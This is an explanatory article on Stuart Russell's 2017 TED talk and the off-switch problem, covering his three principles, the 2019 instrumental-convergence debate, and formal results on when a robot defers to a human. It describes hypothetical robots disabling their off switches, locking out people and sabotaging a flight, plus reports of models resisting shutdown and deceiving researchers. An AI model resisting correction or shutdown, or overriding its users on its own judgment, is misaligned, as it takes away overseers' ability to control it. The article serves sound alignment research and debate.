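# Stuart Russell's 2017 TED talk: the off-switch robot and three principles for beneficial AI

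## What Russell said at TED in April 2017

*3 principles for creating safer AI* is a seventeen-and-a-half-minute talk by Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He gave it on 25 April 2017 in Vancouver at TED2017, one of the conferences where the organisation TED films short lectures to put online for free. The talk is about how a machine that pursues a goal very well can do great harm if the goal is not quite what people wanted, and may also have reason to stop them from correcting it. Russell proposed three principles for building machines that would not behave this way.

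Russell had taught the conventional design to much of the field through *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, which he wrote with Peter Norvig. At the time of the talk, more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries were using the book. In 2016 he set up a research group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, with a grant of over $5.5 million, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. The centre's notice of the talk, *Stuart Russell at TED 2017* (2017), was published on 17 May and described his project as "robots with uncertainty".

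Russell spoke in a session titled "Our Robotic Overlords". According to the TED Blog's recap, *Our robotic overlords* (2017), it opened with a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot delivering a soda to the company's founder on stage. Next came Noriko Arai, who had led a project to build a program that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. She told the audience that the AI of the day could not read, only search and optimise. Russell followed her and began by arguing that this limitation would not last long.

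### From Go to King Midas

Russell's first slide showed Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, who had lost a match to DeepMind's program AlphaGo the year before. The defeat had persuaded many people that AI was moving faster than they had expected. Russell said that acting in the real world is "still a decision problem", although the world is much bigger than a Go board and only partly visible. He predicted that machines would learn to read with understanding, and very soon afterwards would have read everything people have ever written. With more information than any person has, and the ability to look further ahead that AlphaGo had already shown in Go, he expected machines to make better decisions in the real world than people do.

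He hoped this would be a good thing. Everything people value in civilisation rests on intelligence, he said, so with much more of it there would be no real limit on what they could do. He then asked why Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking were talking about the end of the human race.

The worry is much older than their part in the debate. Russell read out a sentence from *Can digital computers think?*, a talk that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, gave on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by cutting their power at the right moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Turing mentioned the power switch only in passing, but Russell told the audience he would come back to it.

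Russell called the general unease "the gorilla problem". A few million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to a species more intelligent than their own, and gorillas' survival now depends on what that species does. Russell showed a picture of gorillas holding a meeting, at which they decided that this had not been a good idea. The comparison illustrates the risk of making something smarter than yourself, but it gives engineers no specific problem to solve, and the only remedy that follows from it is to stop. Russell rejected that remedy, partly because of AI's benefits and partly, he admitted, because he was an AI researcher and wanted to continue. He therefore needed to explain more precisely what would go wrong.

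He found one in Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire. Russell connected the warning with an early program that learned to play checkers better than its creator. Wiener's article does describe such machines, which could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play.

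Russell went on to say that King Midas could have said the same. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. His food, drink and relatives turned to gold, and he died in misery. Russell called stating an objective that does not match what you want "the King Midas problem". *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026) still used the name, applying it to a badly thought-out prompt that leads an advanced system to disaster.

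### Objectives, utility and alignment

Wiener's article has an example that is less vivid than Midas but shows the mechanism more clearly. Someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

In an example with invented numbers, the factory's program chooses between two speeds each week. At full speed, the line has a 90% chance of making 1,000 bottles and a 10% chance of jamming and making none. At half speed, it always makes 500. The program needs a *utility*, a number that measures how good an outcome is for someone, and the programmer has used the bottle count. The program then compares the *expected utility* of each action, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Full speed scores 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1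 × 0 = 900 and half speed scores 500, so the program chooses full speed.

Now suppose the owner can sell only 500 bottles a week, earning £1 on each bottle sold and losing £1 on each one left over. At full speed, a week without a jam earns £500 and loses £500, and a week with a jam brings in nothing. For the owner, full speed is therefore worth £0 on average, while half speed is worth £500. The program's arithmetic was correct, but one of the numbers it used was wrong.

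The count of bottles here is a *fixed objective*, a goal that the machine receives as complete and certain. The *value alignment problem* is how to make a machine's objective match what people want. Making the machine more skilled does not help with this. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, Russell wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". He complained that AI, like economics and statistics before it, had treated the utility function as supplied from outside, so when a machine did something stupid, researchers could blame the goal and still praise the machine.

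In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) gave a mathematical reason to expect large errors. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective constrains them. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. The neglected variable is the pile of unsold stock in the factory example and whether the food stayed edible in the Midas story.

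Russell told the news site The Information in October 2026 that he had first used the word in 2014 and now regretted it, as the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reported. People take it to mean that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want. He considers that unattainable, and his TED talk had already proposed a different approach.

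### Why a wrong objective is hard to correct

If people could always notice a badly chosen goal and stop the machine, the mistake would be only a nuisance. Wiener doubted that they could, because machines act so quickly. His full sentence, of which Russell read only the end, is about machines that people cannot interfere with "because the action is so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the data to step in. Wiener compared the situation to that of the sorcerer's apprentice, who would have drowned if he had needed to look up the spell that stops the broom.

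Russell gave a different reason. A machine with a fixed objective, even one as modest as fetching coffee, fails at it if someone turns the machine off, so it has a reason to disable its own switch even if no one programmed it to fear death. Staying on becomes an *instrumental goal*, something it pursues only because it helps with another goal. Russell told the audience that if they remembered one thing, it should be that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He pointed to the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL's mission conflicts with the crew's aims. The astronaut Dave outwits HAL and switches it off, but Russell said people might not be so lucky against a more intelligent machine.

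This is a stronger claim than Wiener's. Faster monitoring or a slower machine would address Wiener's concern, but if Russell is right, neither is enough, because the machine may plan to evade whoever is monitoring it.

### The three principles

Russell said he was trying to redefine AI to get away from the "classical notion" of machines that intelligently pursue objectives. His new definition has three parts.

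1. **Altruism.** The robot's only objective is "to maximize the realization of human objectives, of human values".
2. **Humility.** The robot does not know what those values are. It has to maximise them all the same.
3. **Learning from human choices.** The robot gets its information about human values mainly by observing what people choose. (Russell gave this one no name on stage.)

Russell used "values" to mean "whatever it is that the human would prefer their life to be like", not "touchy-feely, goody-goody values". *Preferences* is a better word, and it covers how someone takes their coffee as well as whether they want a long life. The definition does not require a person's preferences to be good.

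Russell noted that the first principle breaks one of Isaac Asimov's laws. In Asimov's stories, the third law tells a robot to protect its own existence, so long as this does not conflict with protecting and obeying people. Russell's robot "has no interest in preserving its existence whatsoever". That follows from the word "only" in the principle, since any second goal, even a low-ranked one, would be something the robot pursued apart from what people want. The robot might still step out of the way of a bus, because it can't help anyone if it is wrecked, but it would have no reason to protect itself once its survival stopped serving people. The two designs would often act alike, because Asimov also ranks survival below obedience, but only Asimov's treats survival as a goal in itself.

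Most of the argument depends on the second principle. Russell reasoned from the robot's point of view: a person will switch me off only if I am doing something wrong. I don't know exactly what counts as wrong, but I don't want to do it, so I should let the person switch me off. He added that the strength of the robot's incentive to allow this depends directly on how uncertain it is. He also said he could prove that such a robot is beneficial to the human, but he did not state the theorem. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which he wrote with Berkeley colleagues five months before the talk, presents the underlying model.

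It is less clear how long the uncertainty should last. *Ted 2017* (2017), a BBC news report from the session, describes the robot in the second principle as "initially" uncertain, which allows for it to become certain later.

Russell expected the third principle to puzzle people, because people behave badly and nobody wants a robot that does the same. He answered that the robot studies behaviour to learn the motives behind it, and need not copy it. A passport official may take bribes to send his children to school; a robot that understood this would help with the schooling and would not learn to steal. Working out what someone wants from what they do is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In his essay for Edge, Russell described a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns that the owner wants coffee, without coming to want any itself.

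Russell acknowledged that this would be slow. "The real difficulties, in fact, are us", he said. He gave the example of Lee Sedol, who made a move that lost the game although he wanted to win. A machine that infers preferences directly from actions will misread Lee unless it also has a model of the limits of human thought. Russell thought the hardest problem was that there are many people, and the machine must weigh their preferences against one another. He said there are several ways to do this and asked economists, sociologists and moral philosophers for help. He used two comic sketches, about a digital assistant and a household robot, to show the weighing going wrong. He also gave two reasons for optimism. Machines can learn from the enormous written record of people doing things and other people getting upset about it, and companies have a commercial incentive to get this right, because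 the first home robot to cook the family cat would ruin its maker.

Chris Anderson, who runs TED, then asked why Russell did not reduce everything to one hardwired rule, that the robot complies whenever any human tries to switch it off. "Absolutely not", Russell replied. A self-driving car taking a five-year-old to preschool should not let the child switch it off on the road. The machine should be more willing to be switched off the more rational the person is, and less willing if the person is random or malicious. This large qualification, made in the last minute, means the machine has to judge the person at the switch, and it can judge wrongly.

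### Where the talk came from

Little of this was new in April 2017. Russell's June 2016 essay in *Scientific American*, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, already has the regretful gorillas, Wiener's warning, the coffee robot that disables its off switch, the cooked cat and all three principles. His slides for a workshop that year, *AI: The Story So Far*, list the principles as "Three simple ideas" and mention King Midas alongside Wiener. The closest precursor is a slide deck from January 2017, *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), which quotes Turing, repeats the three ideas and includes the newspaper headline about the cat. None of the three sources uses the labels "altruism" or "humility".

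The earlier versions are more careful in places. The essay says that the machine "may never achieve complete certainty" about human values, which the stage version leaves out. Both sets of slides name a second instrumental goal besides survival, acquiring more resources, and a machine that left its off switch alone could still do damage by pursuing it. Both also include the standard replies to the worry. The response given to one of these, that people can just switch the machine off, is "As if a superintelligent entity would never think of that".

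Apart from the jokes and history, Russell's talk made three claims that evidence can support or weaken. The first was that a fixed objective gives a machine reason to resist being switched off, which he illustrated with a story about coffee. The second was that uncertainty about the objective removes that reason, for which he pointed to a theorem. The third was that machines can learn what people want by watching them, for which he relied mostly on the size of the written record.

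## The imagined cases: the coffee robot, the cooked cat and the meddling assistant

Russell made much of his case at TED through short comic stories. Such stories can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that real machines and companies fit those premises. The coffee story has the strictest logic, because its conclusion follows by simple arithmetic.

### The coffee robot

In the talk, the coffee-fetching robot disables its off switch and, Russell added, would "probably taser all the other people in Starbucks" who might interfere. The deduction about the switch needs five premises:

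1. The robot has a fixed objective, and only the delivery of the coffee counts towards it.
2. If someone switches the robot off on the way, the coffee does not arrive.
3. There is some chance that someone will.
4. The robot is able to disable the switch and can predict the effect of doing so.
5. The robot chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose that coffee is worth 1, no coffee is worth 0, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch the robot off. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. If it disables the switch, nobody can stop it and its expected utility is 1. It will therefore disable the switch unless doing so reduces its utility by more than 0.01, perhaps by using time or battery power. More generally, if *p* is the chance of a switch-off, *V* the value of the coffee and *c* the utility lost by disabling the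 switch, the robot disables it whenever *p* × *V* is greater than *c*.

This calculation involves no survival instinct, which is why Russell read *2001: A Space Odyssey* differently from his critics. In September 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They described HAL as turning on the crew "in an act of self-preservation", and argued that real machines have no such instinct because they did not evolve. Russell's view is that HAL resists because it needs to stay on to complete its mission. A film is not evidence for either view, but the difference matters to engineers, who can avoid building in a survival instinct but won't remove the danger that way if it comes from having a goal.

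### The 2019 debate

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where a commenter named Elliot Olds objected that survival and power are useful for almost any goal. Russell joined the discussion with the example of the coffee robot. A post titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

Russell restated the story as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions open to it, the probability that each action leads to each next situation, and the rewards. In his version, the robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human may switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the human. He wrote that the robot will necessarily press the button, however small the risk from the human, and called this "a simple mathematical observation". He was right as long as pressing the button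 does not itself reduce the robot's expected reward. If it does, even slightly, the robot will leave the button alone when the risk is small enough.

LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build super-intelligent machines are foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives". Once the robot has delivered the coffee, he wrote, it no longer has a drive to preserve itself, and people can turn it off. He argued that competent designers would include safeguard terms in the objective and a way to add more later. If all that failed, he said, the machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack, and a second machine built only to neutralise it would win because specialised machines beat general ones.

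His point about delivery holds for a single cup. Once the coffee arrives, switching the robot off no longer interferes with its goal, so it has no reason to resist. But by then it has already disabled the switch. Many useful goals also have no such end point, as in Olds's example of a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market.

The safeguard terms are a more serious reply. With the same numbers, suppose the designers subtract 0.05 from the robot's utility if it disables its switch. Disabling the switch now scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, which is less than 0.99, so the robot leaves the switch alone. But suppose the robot could also lock the door to keep out everyone who might switch it off, and the designers did not think to penalize this. Locking the door takes a little time, which lowers the robot's utility by only 0.001, so it scores 0.999 and the robot does it.

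| Robot's action | No penalty, 1% risk | Penalty of 0.05, 1% risk | Penalty of 0.05, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Disable the switch | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lock the door | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

With the penalty in place, the robot locks the door. The last column has a second problem, because even if there were no door, a penalty large enough for a 1% risk is too small for a 10% risk, and the robot would go back to disabling its switch. The designers therefore have to foresee every way of avoiding a switch-off and set the right penalty for each one in every situation. They could penalise anything that makes a switch-off less likely, but this would also catch innocent acts such as taking a shorter route, which gives people less time to intervene. Richard Mallah made the general point in the thread that there are too many caveats to add each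 one explicitly to an objective.

LeCun thought this was too gloomy. He compared it to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. He argued that people have always corrected bad objectives as problems came up, through laws for companies and upbringing for children, and that machines should be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly. He suspected the real disagreement was about whether anyone would accidentally build a powerful system with an objective that was both bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable".

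The coffee story explains that "somehow". A robot that expects its owner to change its goal from coffee to tea has the same reason to prevent the change as to prevent being switched off, since either one means less coffee. LeCun's remedy works as long as the machine cannot interfere with it, or gains nothing by doing so. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, raised a similar concern about systems that could foil people's attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful systems to set those objectives.

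Zador questioned a different step, asking who had decided that switching off the human was the best plan, since people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. With the numbers above, if attacking someone carries a 5% chance of retaliation that stops the delivery, the attack scores 0.95 and the robot does better to risk being switched off. Zador compared the killer robot to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but an odd choice. Russell replied that he had only described the optimal plan for the problem as he defined it, and that changing the problem does not refute the answer.

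Zador showed that the step from a disabled switch to tasers in Starbucks needs extra premises about the drawbacks of violence that are missing from the story. He also suggested that an all-powerful robot could protect itself just as well with a force field around its off switch, but Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

Russell answered the question of why anyone would build machines with the wrong objective by saying that companies already did, citing social media systems that choose content to maximise clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app too. Russell took this as a concession, because Facebook had dropped the objective for being wrong, while LeCun saw the change as an ordinary correction.

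The Facebook case is good evidence that capable companies give powerful systems bad objectives, but it does little to support the coffee story, because the system did nothing to stop its owners from changing the objective. Russell's other example, the fossil fuel industry, is closer. He said its companies maximised a fixed objective, profit, and had planned for global warming decades ahead and outwitted everyone who wanted to restrain them. This is resistance to correction, but by people who had their own motives.

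LeCun also questioned whether the model described any existing machine. He wrote that AI systems in 2019 learned in advance to optimise an objective, then carried out their task without regard to that objective. This challenges the fifth premise, though it is partly out of date, since companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. His point still has some force because training a system with a reward does not guarantee that the finished system will calculate how to get more reward, and the coffee deduction applies only to machines that choose actions by their effect on a goal.

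Bengio tried to sum up by suggesting that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the value alignment problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential.

### Would an intelligent robot know better?

A month later the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised another objection in the *New York Times*. She criticized an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in which a climate control system told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, argued that such a machine is a contradiction, because it is supposed to surpass people in general wisdom but lacks common sense. She wrote that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, social judgment and a sense of self. In her view, a machine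 with general intelligence would develop its objectives along with these qualities by living in human society, and nobody could simply "insert" a goal. She admitted that she could not prove this.

Her objection works well against stories in which a machine misunderstands its instructions, but the coffee robot understands its own. It may know that its owner would be horrified by a disabled switch, but its objective gives that knowledge no weight, so the comparison is still 1 against 0.99. Common sense would stop the robot only if it changed the robot's aims as well as its knowledge. Mitchell thought it would, which is a claim about real machines that experiments can test. Some language models tested by the end of 2025 acted to avoid being shut down, and Russell cited such behaviour in court testimony that December, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

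Mitchell also expected generally intelligent machines to take "many decades, if not centuries", which now looks much too long. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thought superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, though he added that they might not.

### The cooked cat

In Russell's second story, a parent is late home from work, and a household robot has to feed the children but finds nothing in the fridge. The robot sees the cat, and because it has not learned human preferences properly, it does not understand that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. Russell showed the headline "Deranged robot cooks kitty for family dinner" and said this one incident would end the domestic robot industry.

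The story illustrates two claims. The first is that a half-learned set of preferences can be dangerous, even in a machine that is trying to help. Suppose dinner is worth 10 to the family and losing a cat they love is worth −1,000. A robot that is sure cats are only food scores the meal at 10 and starts cooking. A robot that allows a 5% chance that the family loves the cat scores it at 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40, and looks for something else. The disaster therefore requires a robot that has not considered that the cat might matter, or has wrongly ruled that out, rather than one that is merely unsure. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Russell suggested that machines with uncertain objectives should be "minimally invasive", leaving alone the parts of the world whose value is unclear to them, which here would include the cat.

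The second, economic claim is that fear of such a headline should make companies get preferences right long before anyone builds a superintelligent machine. This works only if the public hears about the failure and blames the machine, customers can leave, and the loss outweighs what the company gains by moving fast. The cat story meets all these conditions, partly because the victim belongs to the customer.

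The record since 2017 is less encouraging. Character.AI, which ran a popular service for chatting with artificial companions, faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, and Futurism reported in October 2026 that it had declared bankruptcy. The harm was much worse than a cooked cat, although the bankruptcy does not prove that the harm caused the company to fail. The industry did not fail with it, and even the service may survive, since Character.AI announced in December that a buyer had won the platform at auction and would keep it running.

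OpenAI's case is a harder test because the company was much stronger. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reported that the attack had caught the public's attention and that researchers feared safety was falling behind. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models, Sol and Luna, later that month. It then cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

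The cancellation gives some support to Russell's 2017 argument, because a company gave up a valuable product before it could do harm in public. Russell said of the decision, "I think it's about time", according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. But less than two months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The incentive was strong enough to stop one model and delay the product line, which is far short of ending an industry. It may also have mattered that the victim, Hugging Face, was a third party, so OpenAI's own customers had lost nothing and had little reason to leave.

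Russell now describes commercial incentives mainly as a cause of the danger. In 2017 he thought they would encourage safety, because one robot cooking a family's cat would end the domestic robot industry. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, quoted him on a conversation with the unnamed head of an AI company. The executive saw an arms race that no company could leave and only governments could stop, and expected governments to act only after a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". Russell added that investors would not tolerate anyone with second thoughts. He also complained that in the United States "even systems that have explicitly convinced a child to commit suicide" could continue to operate.

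Russell repeated the argument in February 2026 at a summit in New Delhi. In *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) reported that Russell believes each of the main chief executives "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake their company and investors would remove them. Russell also testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. Musk's lawyers were paying him $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, according to SecurityWeek, but he had been saying much the same thing outside court. Industry insiders similarly told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be incompatible with safety.

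The two positions are compatible if the incentive depends on who gets hurt and how soon. A company loses a sale at once if its robot cooks the owner's cat. It loses very little if its model adds slightly to a risk shared by everyone, and it may lose its lead if it delays the model. The economic argument therefore works best for small, visible failures, but Russell needed it to prepare companies for large ones.

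### The meddling assistant

Suppose a company does get its customer's preferences exactly right. Russell's last two stories are about what happens to everyone else.

In the first case, a digital assistant reminds its owner that his wife expects him at seven for their twentieth anniversary dinner. He has forgotten, and he is meeting the secretary-general at 7:30. The assistant had warned him about the clash, but he overrode the warning. It tells him not to worry, because it has arranged for "some kind of computer malfunction" to delay the secretary-general's plane. Russell joked that the assistant was following his wife's values.

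In the second story, by contrast, a man comes home hungry after a day without lunch and asks his robot to make dinner. The robot tells him that people in South Sudan need help more urgently than he does. "So I'm leaving", it says. "Make your own dinner."

The assistant harms outsiders to benefit one household, while the robot counts everybody equally and nobody would buy it. An obvious compromise is for the machine to give strangers' interests some weight, but less than its owner's. To see why this is difficult, take some invented numbers and give the owner's household a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight *w* between 0 and 1. If delaying the plane is worth 10 to the household and does 30 worth of harm to other people in total, the assistant will leave the plane alone only if 30*w* is more than 10, so *w* must be above one third. If dinner is worth 1 to the hungry owner and the robot could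 do 20 worth of good in South Sudan with the same effort, it will stay and cook only if 20*w* is less than 1, so *w* must be below one twentieth.

No single weight produces a machine that behaves acceptably in both stories. Most people would probably distinguish them instead by saying that an assistant must not harm strangers for its owner's convenience but need not abandon its owner to help them. Russell's first principle does not make this distinction, because harming someone and failing to help them both lower the total that the machine has to maximise. A far-sighted robot might still stay and cook, having worked out that if robots keep walking out, people will stop buying them and they will help no one. But it would stay only because the numbers happened to favour staying, and other numbers would change the result.

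Comparing the numbers also assumes that one scale can measure both the owner's hunger and a stranger's. Watching what people choose can reveal what each of them prefers, but it does not directly show whether one person's dinner matters more than another's. Deciding that requires a rule, and choosing the rule is a moral judgment as well as a technical one.

Russell has since proposed, in an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, that AI systems should remain uncertain about their goals and, when they lack information, put humanity's interests above those of an individual user (Daily Baltic, *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands*, 2026). Under that rule, an assistant that lacked information about who else a delay would hurt would not delay the plane, and its owner would have to explain the conflict to his wife or to the secretary-general.

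A rule that favours humanity helps the hungry man much less. Under that rule, a robot that is unsure how to weigh his dinner against a famine would go to South Sudan. The rule also assumes that a machine lacking information can still tell what humanity's interests are, although people disagree about them and the machine would have to weigh their preferences to find out. Companies would also have to sell the machine to individual users. In the same interview, Russell warned that developers train chatbots to please users, even when the pleasing answer is false.

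## What has been proved about a robot that is unsure what people want

The theorem Russell mentioned on stage comes from *The Off-Switch Game*, which he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. It concerns a single decision. The proof is correct, and later disagreement has been about the theorem's assumptions.

### One decision, three options

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action and wants whatever is best for one human. The action has some utility *U* for her, which may be positive or negative. She knows *U* and the robot does not. The robot moves first and has three options:

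- **Act** at once, bypassing the human, for a utility of *U*.
- **Switch itself off**, for a utility of 0.
- **Defer**: propose the action and wait. The human either allows it, for a utility of *U*, or switches the robot off, for 0.

Theorem 1 assumes that the human is rational, which here means she allows the action if *U* is at least zero and blocks it otherwise. Deferring is then never worse for the robot than the other two options, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

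Deferring is never worse than acting at once, because the human blocks only actions that would harm her, and blocking one replaces a loss with zero. It is also never worse than switching off, because she allows only actions that do no harm. Deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero. That is at least max(E[*U*], 0), the value of the better of the other two options.

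The argument holds only if the human's choice depends on *U*. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from being switched off. The expected value of deferring would then be a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, which can't exceed the better of the two. A robot with a fixed objective also gains nothing by deferring, because it has no uncertainty about its goal for her choice to resolve.

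### Booking a hotel

Russell later illustrated the theorem with a robot deciding whether to book its owner an expensive hotel. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, calculates the value of each option. The robot believes that the booking's utility to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth the average, 10. If the robot asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. A rejected booking is worth 0, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

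If the range is instead −10 to 90, the robot is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The robot still defers, but it gains only 0.5 instead of 8.

Both ranges are 100 wide, and the robot is equally unsure of the exact value in each, but they differ in how likely the booking is to be a mistake and how bad a mistake it could be. Russell's remark in the talk that the incentive depends on the degree of uncertainty therefore needs some care. A robot that puts the utility somewhere between 0 and 20 is still uncertain, but it gains nothing by asking, since its owner would never refuse.

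### When the person gives the wrong answer

So far the owner's answer has been perfectly reliable. Neth supposes instead that it is misleading with some small probability *e*, since the robot might mishear her or she might be lying, perhaps even to herself. In the first hotel example, good bookings add 18 to the average and bad ones subtract 8. The robot now makes only a share 1 − *e* of the good bookings and also makes a share *e* of the bad ones, so deferring is worth 18(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 18 − 26*e*. Booking without asking is still worth 10, so it is better than deferring once *e* exceeds 8/26, or about 31%. In the second example, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, and booking without asking is better once *e* exceeds about 1.2%.

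| Range of possible utility | Book without asking | Defer, no errors | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The 1.2% is Neth's own figure. The other error rates are new arithmetic by the same method.

The two kinds of error do not matter equally. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula that allows a different rate for each. In the 1.2% case, almost all the loss comes from the owner refusing hotels she would have liked. A confident robot therefore has much more reason to bypass an over-cautious owner than a careless one.

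The 1.2% threshold is low partly because Neth's model makes errors equally likely whatever the stakes. *The Off-Switch Game* uses a model in which errors become rarer as the stakes rise. The human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5 and the same range of −10 to 90, the owner wrongly refuses a hotel worth 1 to her 45% of the time, but refuses one worth 45 only about once in 8,000 times. Her answers are wrong about 6% of the time overall, five times Neth's threshold, yet deferring is worth about 40.2 and the robot still asks. The robot can thus tolerate a fair number of mistakes if they are mostly about things that hardly matter, though mishearing and lying need not follow that pattern.

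Neth also separates deferring from learning, which the original paper treated as nearly the same thing. At an error rate of 2%, a "no" in the second example means there is an 84% chance that the owner dislikes the hotel. But she would lose only 5 on average if she dislikes it and gain 45 if she likes it, so booking is still worth about 2.8 after she has refused. Such a robot would be willing to hear her answer but would book the hotel even if she said no.

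Some agents might not want information even when it is free. The mathematician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average, but his proof applies only to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact revision also takes too much computation for large problems, so a realistic machine could not be certain of managing it. Neth shows that such an agent would sometimes turn down free information, but not how often.

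### Why not hardwire obedience?

After the talk, Chris Anderson suggested giving the robot no choice about deferring, which would stop it from reasoning its way out. Russell's counterexample was a child in a self-driving car. *The Off-Switch Game* uses the same example, with a toddler, and explains it with Corollary 1. Under this result, a robot that is certain of *U* has no reason to defer unless the human is perfectly rational. The car is nearly certain that it should drive safely to school, and the toddler's wish to stop gives it almost no information about whether something is wrong.

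Theorem 2 covers the cases in between. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its utility, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of her knowledge, and the second is the utility that would be lost if her interventions were random. For the toddler, the first term is close to zero.

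In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued more generally against blind obedience. In their model, a human gives an order at every step, and the robot can follow it or do what it thinks she would prefer, based on all her orders so far. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise it does better by sometimes disobeying, because after seeing many orders it can tell which ones don't fit the rest and avoid repeating her mistakes.

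All this counts against Anderson's rule as he worded it, because it covered "any human". It counts much less against a rule that lets only certain adults switch the robot off. Under that rule the toddler doesn't get a switch, and a car company can decide who does without relying on the car to judge how rational its passengers are.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that designers should first ask when they want a machine to shut down. Resisting shutdown may be harmless or even desirable in some tasks. The cases that matter for arguments about existential risk are those in which continuing would lead to human extinction or something comparable. Thorstad thinks a request to stop would itself be strong evidence of danger in those cases, so a machine that cared about human preferences would usually want to comply. He compares the machine to his dog, which wants to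 eat something foul on a walk but drops it when told to.

This extends the reasoning of the off-switch game, since an urgent request from alarmed engineers carries far more information than a toddler's. But the request helps only if it comes in time. Neth describes a robot with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough in the plan, it goes ahead without asking, and people find out only after the sky has changed.

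Another approach is to build obedience into the robot's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving an instruction to shut down strict priority over every other task. The robot would compare its options on obedience first and consider anything else only to break a tie, so no amount of coffee could outweigh the instruction. This is close to what Anderson suggested, and the toddler is still a problem unless the designers specify whose instructions count.

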